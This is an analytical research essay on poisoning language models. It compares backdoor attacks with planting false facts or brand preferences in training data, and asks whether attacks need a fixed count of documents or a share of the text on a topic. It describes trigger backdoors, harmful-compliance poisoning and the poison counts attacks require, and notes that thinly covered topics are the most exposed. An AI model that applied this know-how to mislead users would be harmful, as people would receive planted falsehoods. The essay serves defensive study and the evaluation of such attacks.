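# Poisoning a language model's beliefs when true text competes: fixed number of documents or share of the topic?

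## Why true text on a topic may blunt planted falsehoods

Data poisoning is the planting of text in a language model's training data so that the model later writes what the attacker wants. Most research on it concerns backdoors, where the model misbehaves only if the prompt contains a particular string, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might teach a model to produce gibberish whenever the prompt contains a certain nonsense word. An attacker might instead teach a model a falsehood, such as that California is larger than Texas. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) did both in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, and one of their models wrote that Texas covers 121,500 square miles and California 126,500.

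Ordinary web text contradicts only one of these two lessons. Nobody has published a page on what should follow the nonsense word, but atlases, encyclopedias and quiz sites all list Texas as the larger of the two states, and a model trained on the web trains on them too. Clean text that contradicts the poison is competing evidence, and how much it protects the model is an open question.

Poisoning of the California sort is belief manipulation, which aims to change which of two or more competing claims or preferences a model favours, for every user and without a trigger. "Belief" here is shorthand for what the model tends to write, and implies nothing about minds. The target can be a fact or a preference, such as HP printers over Epson ones. Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes false content that works the same way, entering in training and needing no cue in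 the prompt afterwards. The field's vocabulary developed around attacks with triggers, so it fits these attacks poorly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) classes them under the "identity trigger", meaning a trigger that leaves the prompt unchanged.

### How planted text reaches an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, much of it scraped from the web, and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant, typically by training it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers.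 Outsiders can reach pretraining more easily than post-training because anyone can put up a web page, whereas, as Zhang and colleagues point out, companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand.

Suppose the corpus contains both planted and true pages about the two states. Each planted page makes the model slightly more likely to answer "California" when asked which is larger, and each true page offsets this by making "Texas" slightly more likely. The nonsense word occurs only in planted documents, so no true text competes with them directly. Clean text does oppose gibberish in general, since nearly all of it trains the model to continue passages coherently. But the model can learn to produce gibberish only when the trigger appears, and ordinary text then does little to reverse that exception.

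So far this is only an argument from how training works, though there is at least a hint that true text influences what models learn. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer the correct answer to a question even though their training corpora are full of contradictory ones.

Planted text can also reach an answer without any training. Many chatbots use retrieval: when a user asks something, the system searches the web and adds the results to the model's prompt. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put the writer first and cited a fictitious championship as evidence. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, retrieval is almost certainly the explanation,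 because a day is far too short for a pretraining run. The topic also made the stunt easier, because hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating tech journalists. It was a data void, a query on which little reliable text exists.

### The 250-document result

Until late 2025, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually reported the amount of poisoned text as a percentage of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues mostly used 0.1%, which is a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus. By this measure, an attacker appears to need more planted text for each new generation of models. Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged this practice in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

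They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier work had found to be the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

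Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary list. The researchers tested each finished model by giving it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and comparing the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so gibberish has high perplexity. Text was visibly degraded once perplexity rose by 50.

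At every model size, 100 poisoned documents failed and 250 raised perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training text, the larger model should have been much harder to poison.

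Souly and colleagues then tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German on seeing the trigger. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the proportion of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, whatever the proportion. Packing many poisoned examples into one training batch raised the number required. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. The amount of clean text Pythia had trained on before the poisoning began made little difference.

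The third behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, and the poison was added during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the fine-tuning set grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In curves fitted to these results, the required number grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely grows at all, although the authors warn that other formulas could fit the same range.

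Later work on another triggered behaviour supports the same principle but gives a different number. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs in which poisoned examples taught a model to make hidden calls to software tools. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 of them were 49% of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one behaviour in one set-up. The more general finding is that each such backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned documents, and that adding clean data barely changes that number.

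### What the experiments left out

In their discussion, Souly and colleagues recommend analysing poisoning attacks by the absolute number of poisoned examples. They argue that larger models become easier targets because attackers have more places on the web to plant text, while the number of poisoned examples they need stays the same. But the study tested only "a narrow subset of backdoors", and it remains open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a partner in the study, limits the claim in its public account to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

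The paper's appendix on the choice of test behaviours lists belief manipulation among the things a trigger could set off, and classes it with the insertion of vulnerable code as a subtler change than a collapse into gibberish. To test a subtler change, the authors chose a switch to German because it is easy to score objectively. They never tested a false fact or a brand preference, with or without a trigger. The appendix also sorts behaviours by complexity, which is separate from competing evidence. "California is larger than Texas" is very simple to learn, so if it is hard to plant, the likely reason is everything else the model has learned about Texas.

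In the pretraining experiments, the planted documents supplied essentially all the text about what follows the trigger, whatever the size of the corpus. The fine-tuning sets did contain something like opposing examples, which were harmful questions without the trigger, answered with refusals. But the researchers always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples, and increased only the harmless material on other subjects. The experiments therefore show that *unrelated* clean text does little to dilute a backdoor. They don't test what happens when the opposing text grows while the poison stays fixed, which is the usual situation for someone trying to plant a falsehood about a well-known subject.

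Even the refusals were not full contradictions, because the trigger distinguished the two sorts of question. For backdoors, clean text of a similar kind can help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples that may fail to install a backdoor on its own can install one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples show the model that its behaviour should depend on the trigger. The results in *SilentCall* are consistent with this. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never showed the backdoor behaviour without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when most examples were poisoned. Belief manipulation has no trigger for true text to make clearer, so a page that gives the true area of Texas should not help the attacker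 in this way.

Some of Souly and colleagues' follow-up tests suggest that the relevance of clean text matters more than its volume. When they poisoned a model early in fine-tuning and continued with harmless examples, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 of them. In another model, trained to switch to German, as few as 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviours differed, and in both cases the clean examples came after the poison instead of competing with it from the start. Still, one would expect a gap of that size if text aimed at the planted behaviour removes it far more effectively than other text.

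### A fixed count or a share of the topic

There are two simple hypotheses about belief manipulation.

Under the fixed-count hypothesis, poisoning a model's beliefs works the same way as planting a backdoor. The model favours the planted claim once it has trained on a certain number of planted documents, however much true text on the same subject the corpus contains. Success therefore depends on the poison count, which is the absolute number of planted documents or tokens.

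Under the topic-share hypothesis, planted documents succeed only when they make up a large enough fraction of the training text that bears on the claim. This fraction, the topic share, differs from the corpus share, which is the planted fraction of all training tokens. Zhang and colleagues' 0.1% is a corpus share.

Some invented figures illustrate how the fixed-count and topic-share hypotheses differ. If 250 planted documents contradict a claim that 10,000 clean documents address, their share of the topic is about 2.4%. If the corpus grows until 100,000 clean documents address the claim, their share falls to about 0.25%. If the 250 documents instead target a small company that only 20 clean documents mention, their share is over 90%. The fixed-count hypothesis predicts the same result in all three cases. Under the topic-share hypothesis, the model's beliefs about the company are highly vulnerable,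 while its belief in the widely covered claim is probably safe.

The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues don't show which hypothesis is right, because both predict much the same result. The planted text's share of the relevant material was constant throughout, so a topic-share rule would also have required a near-constant number of planted documents. The rule would need to include a minimum number of documents, since 100 were too few.

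If a fixed number of planted documents is enough, a larger corpus gives no protection, and anyone who can get a few hundred pages past the filters can change a model's answer on any subject. The defender then has to find those pages or repair the model afterwards. If what matters is the planted documents' share of the text on a topic, only well-covered facts are protected, and publishing accurate text becomes a defence. A larger corpus then helps only where it adds true text on the point in question, so a trillion more tokens of computer code would not protect facts about a rare disease. Attackers also choose their targets, and much of what is commercially worth lying about, such as a new product or a minor competitor, is thinly covered.

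People already apply the 250 figure without settling which hypothesis holds. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, states that in poisoning generally the number of samples matters and the rate does not, citing the backdoor result. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) start from 250 documents and estimate that an attacker would have to seed comments on between 100,000 and a million web pages. That is a fair estimate for a backdoor, but their own test on models was about preferences between rival brands, and they set the amount of poison as a share of all pretraining tokens. If such preferences depend on topic share, an attacker might need far more or far fewer pages than they estimate, depending on how much people have already written about the brands.

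The truth may well lie between a fixed number and a fixed share. Planted documents might have no effect below some minimum count, and above it the number needed might grow with the amount of opposing text, but less than proportionally. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that implanting a false fact in an already trained model typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents, with less plausible facts needing more. That is far more than the 250 in the backdoor work, and the effect of plausibility fits the idea that earlier true text makes a falsehood harder to implant. But the two lines of work used different documents, stages of training and measures of success, so the gap between the numbers proves little.

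A clean test would hold the planted documents fixed and add true text on the topic in one run and the same amount of unrelated text in another. The fixed-count hypothesis predicts that neither addition matters. The topic-share hypothesis predicts that the true text weakens the attack and the unrelated text does not. Raising the percentage of poison in a corpus of constant size cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because the number of planted documents rises along with their share of the corpus and of the topic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, find that a model's general quality on clean text declines roughly as a power of the poison rate. But each poisoned model trained on as many tokens as its clean counterpart, so at any given point in training a higher rate also meant more poison.

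## Choosing a measure of a changed belief

Testing the fixed-count and topic-share hypotheses requires measuring how much a model's belief has changed. Researchers can compare the probabilities the model gives to answers written in advance, or they can grade answers the model writes itself. The same model can look thoroughly poisoned on one measure and almost unaffected on another.

### Comparing two prewritten answers

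The simplest measure is pairwise preference, which tests whether the model gives the planted answer a higher probability than one named alternative. Zhang and colleagues used it for both brands and facts. For each comparison, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. They put 40 of the questions into the training data with the planted answer and kept 10 for testing. The attack succeeds on a test question if

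p(planted answer | question) > p(alternative answer | question)

Here p(answer | question) is the probability that the model would continue the question with exactly that answer. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the answer in turn. For a question about ink, the two answers might be "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the brands swapped. The researchers supply both sentences and read off their probabilities, so the model writes nothing during this test.

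Pairwise preference records only which answer wins. The log-likelihood margin also records by how much:

margin = log p(planted answer | question) − log p(alternative answer | question)

A margin of zero means the model assigns the two answers equal probability, and a positive margin means it assigns the planted answer a higher probability. With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.69 means the odds of the planted answer against the alternative have doubled. The figures below are invented.

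| Question | Model | p(HP answer) | p(Epson answer) | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | Clean | 0.02 | 0.03 | Epson | −0.41 |
| Ink | Poisoned | 0.04 | 0.03 | HP | +0.29 |
| Reliability | Clean | 0.01 | 0.05 | Epson | −1.61 |
| Reliability | Poisoned | 0.04 | 0.05 | Epson | −0.22 |

The pairwise score for HP rises from 0% to 50%, entirely because of the ink question. It doesn't change on the reliability question, even though the poison quadrupled the odds of the HP answer there and only doubled them on ink. The average margin reflects both changes, rising from −1.01 to +0.03. Neither measure shows what else the model might write. In the last row, the two sentences together account for 9% of the probability, and the other 91% goes to other wordings and other answers.

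Averages can also hide a minority of changed beliefs. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained existing models further on mixtures of true and false statements. In one run, 10% of the statements were false, and they calculated the margin from the first token of each answer. The average margin still clearly favoured the truth, but the model gave the planted falsehood in 8% of its written answers.

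Answer length can distort any comparison of this kind. Each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to score lower. A common correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does for multiple-choice mathematics questions. But then a long answer full of predictable words can score well even if the one word that matters is improbable. Adding up the log-probabilities without dividing doesn't generally make answers of different lengths comparable. Churina and colleagues use this method and claim that it does, although few of their answers are longer than one token. It is safer to use answers of equal length, and swapping two brand names within a sentence usually achieves this.

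### When there are many ways to be wrong

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* shows by calculation that pairwise preference can make a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose half the text on a question gives the correct answer, and the other half contains N different errors in equal amounts. A model that copies these frequencies, with no preference for the truth, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/N. With one error, the two answers tie. With two errors, the correct answer wins each comparison by 0.5 to 0.25, and with ten it wins by 0.5 to 0.05. The correct answer therefore wins every pair whenever N is 2 or more, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right.

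The alternative is to compare the correct answer with all the false ones together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false 1) + … + P(false N))

For the model that copies frequencies, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + N × 0.5/N), which equals 0.5 for any N. The choice of measure makes a large difference in practice. In one set of models trained on contradictory solutions to mathematics problems, the correct solution won 87.4% of pairs but had a share of 59.0%.

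The choice of measure can affect whether true text appears to protect a belief. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 accurate pages about a solvent's boiling point and 1,000 planted pages that give ten different wrong figures. If the model gives each figure as often as it appears in those pages, it will be wrong half the time. A pairwise test would still strongly favor the correct figure over any one wrong figure, so a researcher might conclude that the accurate pages had defeated the attack. If all the planted pages gave the same wrong figure, the pairwise test would show a tie. The attack would appear stronger, even though the amount of planted text and the model's error rate had not changed.

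Most belief manipulation promotes a single claim, so the planted side is less likely to split in this way. The choice of alternative can still mislead, because HP may beat Epson in the test even though the model recommends Canon when asked an open question.

A benchmark of 50% is right only when there is as much true text as false. If every page carries equal weight, a model that copies frequencies gives the planted claims a combined share equal to their share of the topic. With three accurate pages for every planted one, it gives the truth 75%. Any departure from this benchmark shows whether training favours the true claim or the planted one more than its frequency would explain.

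The drawback is that someone has to list every false answer. A question about which of two states is larger has only one, and a program that generates errors can list them all, but for ordinary prose this is usually impossible. Long lists are also a problem because models give some probability to answers they have never encountered. In one test with about 2,800 candidate names, an 86-million-parameter model trained only on true text gave the correct name 5.6% of the probability. A low share therefore doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

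### Letting the model answer

Users of a chatbot see the answers it writes, so the error rate in those answers is closer to their experience. To calculate it, researchers ask the model a set of questions and count how often it states the planted claim. They also have to decide how to count answers that match neither the planted claim nor the true one. These answers, which Churina and colleagues call ambiguous, typically made up 25–35% of the total. In the run with 10% false statements, 64% of answers were correct, 8% were the planted falsehood and 28% were ambiguous. The error rate for that run is 8% if ambiguous answers stay in the total but don't count as errors, 11% if they are left out, and 36% if they count as errors.

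Refusals cause a similar problem. In *Believe It or Not*, the graders left unclear answers out of the score. The original model refused about half of the questions about events after its training data ended, but the version trained on false facts refused only about 20%. The two scores therefore cover different sets of answers and are harder to compare.

Error rates also depend on how the model picks its words. Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Chatbots often sample instead, choosing each token at random in proportion to its probability. If the model that copies frequencies had ten possible errors, each a single token, it would answer correctly every time with greedy decoding but be wrong half the time with sampling. The problem that distorts pairwise scores can therefore also affect generated answers.

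Researchers often use another language model to grade the answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that such graders agreed almost perfectly with people when given a reference answer, but poorly without one. For belief manipulation, it makes sense to give the grader both the true claim and the planted one. Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade, but the same study found that models can often pick the right option without seeing the question.

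### Why a likelihood shift may never reach a user

Suppose poisoning raises the probability of a pro-HP sentence from one in a million to three in a million, while the matching pro-Epson sentence stays at two in a million. HP now wins the pairwise test. But when asked to choose between the two brands, the model may still nearly always answer that the choice depends on the buyer's needs.

Tests on another subject suggest that such disagreements are common. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied whether models refer to people with the correct pronouns. They converted three existing datasets to score the same items both by probability and by generated text. Across six models, the two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items. One reason is that a model may be very unlikely to write the kind of sentence the probability test uses. The same difficulty applies to planted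 beliefs, though the rate of disagreement could be higher or lower.

The belief-manipulation scores from Zhang and colleagues and from Graf and colleagues both come from pairwise comparisons of prewritten answers. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a percentage of "model responses that favor" the target, which could easily suggest that the models wrote them. They do print some answers their models wrote, including the one about Texas and California, but these are examples and don't provide an error rate.

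Even an error rate can miss answers that mislead without stating the planted claim. Subramonian and colleagues had people review 2,400 generated texts and found behaviour that the automatic scoring had not captured, such as avoiding pronouns altogether. In specialised fields, the reviewers need to be experts. In one study of planted medical misinformation, for example, clinicians reviewed free-text answers. Expert review is slow, so samples tend to be small. Reviewers should not know which model is poisoned, and they should also see answers from a clean model, because models make many harmful mistakes unrelated to the planted text.

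For some purposes, how a model uses a fact matters more than whether it repeats it. One false fact in *Believe It or Not* was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of the true 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one. Tests like these can reveal effects that direct questions miss, but they are noisier because a maintenance budget, for example, depends on much besides oven temperature.

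The results can also conflict. A model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Whether that model "believes" the claim has no single correct answer. The physics problems are more relevant to someone worried about faulty engineering calculations, and the criticism task to someone who wants a fact-checking tool.

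### Separating the poison from everything else

On any measure, a poisoned model's score is hard to interpret without its score before poisoning. Before any poisoning, the models in Graf and colleagues' experiment favoured the brand the attacker would promote in 51–57% of comparisons. A poisoned score of 60% could therefore represent an effect of 3 to 9 percentage points. The problem is worse for plausible falsehoods. In *Believe It or Not*, the unedited model already favoured many of the false claims about recent events, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising.

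A poisoned model is best compared with a matched clean control, which is a model trained identically except that the planted text is absent or replaced by true text. The original model is a poor substitute if the attack involved further training, because further training changes answers even when the text is clean. Churina and colleagues found that unpoisoned training lowered their models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, though by much less than poisoned training did. If they had compared the poisoned models only with the originals, they would have blamed the poison for the whole decline.

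The stricter control replaces the planted text with true text in the same style, so it also shows what the model learned from the style. In all nine sample questions that Graf and colleagues print, the promoted brand comes before its rival. If the other questions follow the same pattern, a model could score well just by learning to favour whichever brand comes first. Training a control model on the opposite preference and asking it the same questions would reveal this, as would reversing the order of the brands in the test.

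Prompts in the poison's own format are also likely to exaggerate the effect. During training, a model learns what tends to follow a particular kind of text, so the planted answer is most probable when the prompt looks like the planted documents. Users rarely write such prompts. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own poison. In their largest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison without question-and-answer labels raised the preference score by 18.2 points. After fine-tuning, when the questions were in a chat format, the effect had disappeared (−0.3 points). The format and the stage of training changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Zhang and colleagues used a harder test. They wrote their poison in the chat formats of five other models and tested in a format the poison had never used. Churina and colleagues put each question in ten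 ways, including as a sentence to complete and as a false statement for the model to reject.

The stage of training also matters because most people use post-trained assistants. Even when Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as a chat transcript, its effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 19.0 points before fine-tuning to 2.6 afterwards. An effect that small could be due to chance. A number called the seed controls random choices in training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents, so two runs that differ only in their seeds can give different results. Testing one model on more questions measures that model more precisely but doesn't show how much another run would differ. After fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues' five clean models, one of each size, ranged from 51.3% to 56.5%. That spread is twice as large as the 2.6-point effect, though some of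 it may come from the models' sizes.

### A checklist for reported effects

- How did a matched clean model score on the same questions? The effect is the difference between the two scores.
- Which alternatives did the test offer, and might the model prefer an answer that was not among them?
- Did the prompts resemble the planted text, or the way people normally ask?
- Did the researchers test a base model or a post-trained assistant?
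- How many seeds did they use, and how much did the results vary between them?

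## Stating the dose as a count, a share of the corpus or a share of the topic

A change in a model's answers means little until one knows how much planted text produced it. Researchers can state that amount, the dose, as a poison count, a corpus share or a topic share. In symbols, with n_f for the number of planted tokens (f for false), n_t for the number of true tokens that bear on the same claim, and D for the number of tokens in the whole corpus:

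poison count = n_f

corpus share = n_f / D

topic share = n_f / (n_f + n_t)

The choice of measure matters mainly when someone applies the result to a different corpus. Within one experiment, anyone who knows D and n_t can convert one figure into another.

### A simple model of competition

The simplest model of competing evidence works like a weighted vote:

P(false answer) = w_f n_f / (w_f n_f + w_t n_t)

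Here P(false answer) is the probability that the model gives the planted answer, assuming it gives either that or the true one. The weights w_f and w_t are how far an average token of planted text and of true text, respectively, moves the answer. True text might have the larger weight because its authors agree with one another, or planted text might because it repeats the claim in every sentence.

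If the weights are equal, the formula gives the topic share, which is the benchmark for a model that copies frequencies. Researchers can estimate the ratio of the weights by training a model on known amounts of each kind of text and measuring how far its output departs from that benchmark.

Dividing the probability of the planted answer by that of the true one gives the odds:

P(false answer) / P(true answer) = (w_f / w_t) × (n_f / n_t)

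These odds double when the planted text doubles and halve when the true text doubles. An attacker who wants even odds needs n_f = (w_t / w_f) × n_t. If a true token has three times the weight of a planted one, the attacker needs three planted tokens for every true one. The formula does not include the size of the corpus, D, so the amount of unrelated text has no effect.

### When the corpus grows

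Suppose the corpus grows to k times its size and the attacker wants the same effect as before. If the effect depends on the count, the attacker still needs n_f tokens. If it depends on the share of the corpus, the attacker needs k × n_f tokens, whether the claim is famous or obscure.

If success depends on the poисoned documents' share of the topic, the number needed grows in proportion to the true text on that topic. If the added text covers the topic as densely as the original text, the number needed is again k × n_f, the same as when corpus share matters. If the added text contains nothing on the topic, the number stays at n_f, as it would under a fixed count.

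In the invented example below, a topic fills 0.01% of a 100-billion-token corpus, which is 10 million true tokens. The attacker plants 1 million tokens, or roughly 600 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. The last two rows are for an obscure topic with 10,000 true tokens in either corpus.

| Corpus | True tokens on the topic | Planted tokens | Corpus share | Topic share |
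|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 million | 1 million | 0.001% | 9.1% |
| 10 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| 10 trillion | 1 billion | 100 million | 0.001% | 9.1% |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.001% | 99% |
| 10 trillion | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.00001% | 99% |

With equal weights, the last column is also the predicted probability of the planted answer. On the well-covered topic, the larger corpus cuts this probability from 9.1% to 0.1%, and keeping it at 9.1% takes 100 million planted tokens. On the obscure topic, the larger corpus does not lower the probability. The corpus share is a poor guide to the predicted probability, which is 9.1% in two of the three rows with a share of 0.001% and 99% in the other.

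Unequal weights matter far more on topics with plenty of true text. If true text had ten times the weight of planted text, the planted answer's probability in the smaller corpus would fall from 9.1% to about 1% on the well-covered topic, but only from 99% to 91% on the obscure one.

### Where the simple model can fail

It is difficult to decide which text to count. Only text that affects the answer to a given prompt competes, and a page about Texan barbecue doesn't help settle which state is larger. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) notes that studies of natural corpora estimate how often a model has seen a fact from how often the entity appears. This overcounts when a page names the entity without stating the fact. *LMEnt* (2025) is stricter and counts only passages that contain both the subject and the answer. That rule can still miss relevant text. *From Data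 to Knowledge* (2025) points out that other passages may contain enough information for the model to work out the fact or make an educated guess. For example, a table of driving distances across Texas is weak evidence of the state's size.

The form of the prompt also matters, so a planted page may influence the answer to one version of a question and not another. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a commonsense test, into pretraining data. The models then did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions of the same questions than on questions they had never seen, and more copies in training made the results worse still.

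The formula also has no lower limit. It predicts that a model will always give the planted answer if a single planted page is the only text on the topic, but a model may learn nothing from one page. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports a sharp threshold of this kind. The researchers generated biographies of 320,000 invented people, mixed them with web text and trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens. The models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% or less of the mixture, and recall improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, recall stayed close to zero even when the researchers trained for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

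No text contradicted those biographies, so corpus share can matter even without competing claims. Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. A small model reduces its errors most by using its parameters for patterns in the web text, unless the biographies are frequent enough that learning them reduces errors more. Larger models have a lower threshold. The threshold probably matters less to someone planting one falsehood than to someone teaching a model 1.6 million facts. The researchers got better recall by using a random subset of the biographies, so that each remaining fact appeared more often.

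Unrelated text may also weaken what a model learns, contrary to the formula. Wei and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, each up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every task when the corpus was larger. Many of the biographies were of invented people, so the extra text is unlikely to have contradicted them.

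Forgetting is a likely reason, since the copies were on average five times as far apart in the larger corpus. When the researchers inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than when the texts were spread throughout. Souly and colleagues saw no comparable dilution when they varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size. But their backdoors were so far above the threshold for success that a moderate weakening would not have made any of them fail.

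Repetition has diminishing returns. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, models of 360 million parameters learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and hardly improved after about 1,000. If repetition worked the same way for opposing claims, a frequently stated truth would lose much of its advantage. For example, if each side's weight were the logarithm of its number of statements, 10,000 planted statements would have 40% of the total weight against a million true ones, instead of the 1% given by the simple formula.

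However, no text contradicted those facts, and the plateau may only mean that the models already knew them. When a corpus contains contradictory statements, a model that gives the planted answer more often than the corpus does can still reduce its errors by giving the true answer more often. Further true text could therefore keep affecting the model long after it has learned both claims.

The same number of tokens can also carry different amounts of evidence. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated statement of a fact with training on varied examples of it. After repetition, the models' scores were 26–28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, because many answers were only approximately right. These models also did worse than those trained on varied examples on questions that required applying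 the fact or combining it with others. A million tokens of varied pages would probably change answers more than a million tokens of one repeated page, so the varied pages would have a higher w_f in the formula.

Larger models learn more from each exposure. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that earlier research on memorisation consistently found this, and Wei and colleagues found it too. Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the dilution from a larger corpus. But when two claims compete, a larger model also learns more from each true page. If w_f and w_t rise in the same proportion, the increases cancel out, and a larger model helps the attacker only by lowering the minimum exposure.

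The formula describes a smooth average, but models learn individual facts erratically. The models in *LMEnt* forgot some facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. Churina and colleagues found that beliefs flipped in abrupt steps as the model trained on more poison.

### Why most experiments cannot separate the accounts

Most experiments add more poison to a corpus of fixed size, which raises the count, the share of the corpus and the share of the topic together. Zhang and colleagues did this when they tested their gibberish attack at rates from 0.0001% to 0.1%.

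Graf and colleagues used the same three corpus shares at five model sizes. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more planted tokens for a larger model. We can therefore compare models that trained on similar numbers of planted tokens but at corpus shares ten times apart. The token counts in the table are approximate and are calculated from the model sizes. The effects are in percentage points above a clean model of the same size.

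| Parameters | Corpus share | Planted tokens | Effect before fine-tuning | Effect after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

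Before fine-tuning, the 65-million and 709-million-parameter models show similar effects at similar counts, despite the tenfold difference in corpus share. Their topic shares probably also differ about tenfold, since all the corpora came from the same web data and the brands should appear at about the same rate in each. These results are consistent with a fixed count, but the larger model may have learned more from each planted token, which would hide any dilution.

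After fine-tuning, the effect is smaller at the lower share in every pair. This could be because the share matters or, again, because of model size, since the larger models generally lost more of the effect during fine-tuning. Comparing models of the same size would rule out the second explanation, but at a fixed 40 tokens per parameter, those models also have corpora of the same size.

### Damage to overall quality

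The power law that Halder and colleagues found describes something different, the loss of general quality as the poison rate rises. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and two kinds of poison, in which a trigger came before either gibberish or French. For each poisoned model they calculated the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, compared with a matched clean model:

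Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C ε^a

The poison rate, ε, is a share of the corpus, and C and a come from fitting a curve to the results. Doubling the rate doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The paper proves that a should generally equal 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate around a well-defined optimum. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length.

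This power law does not show whether beliefs depend on a count or a share, and the paper says it did not measure whether attacks succeeded. Perplexity on clean text is an average over every subject, so a model could start writing that California is larger than Texas with almost no change in that average, or become worse at everything without adopting any particular falsehood. The poison also had no true text on the same topic to compete with.

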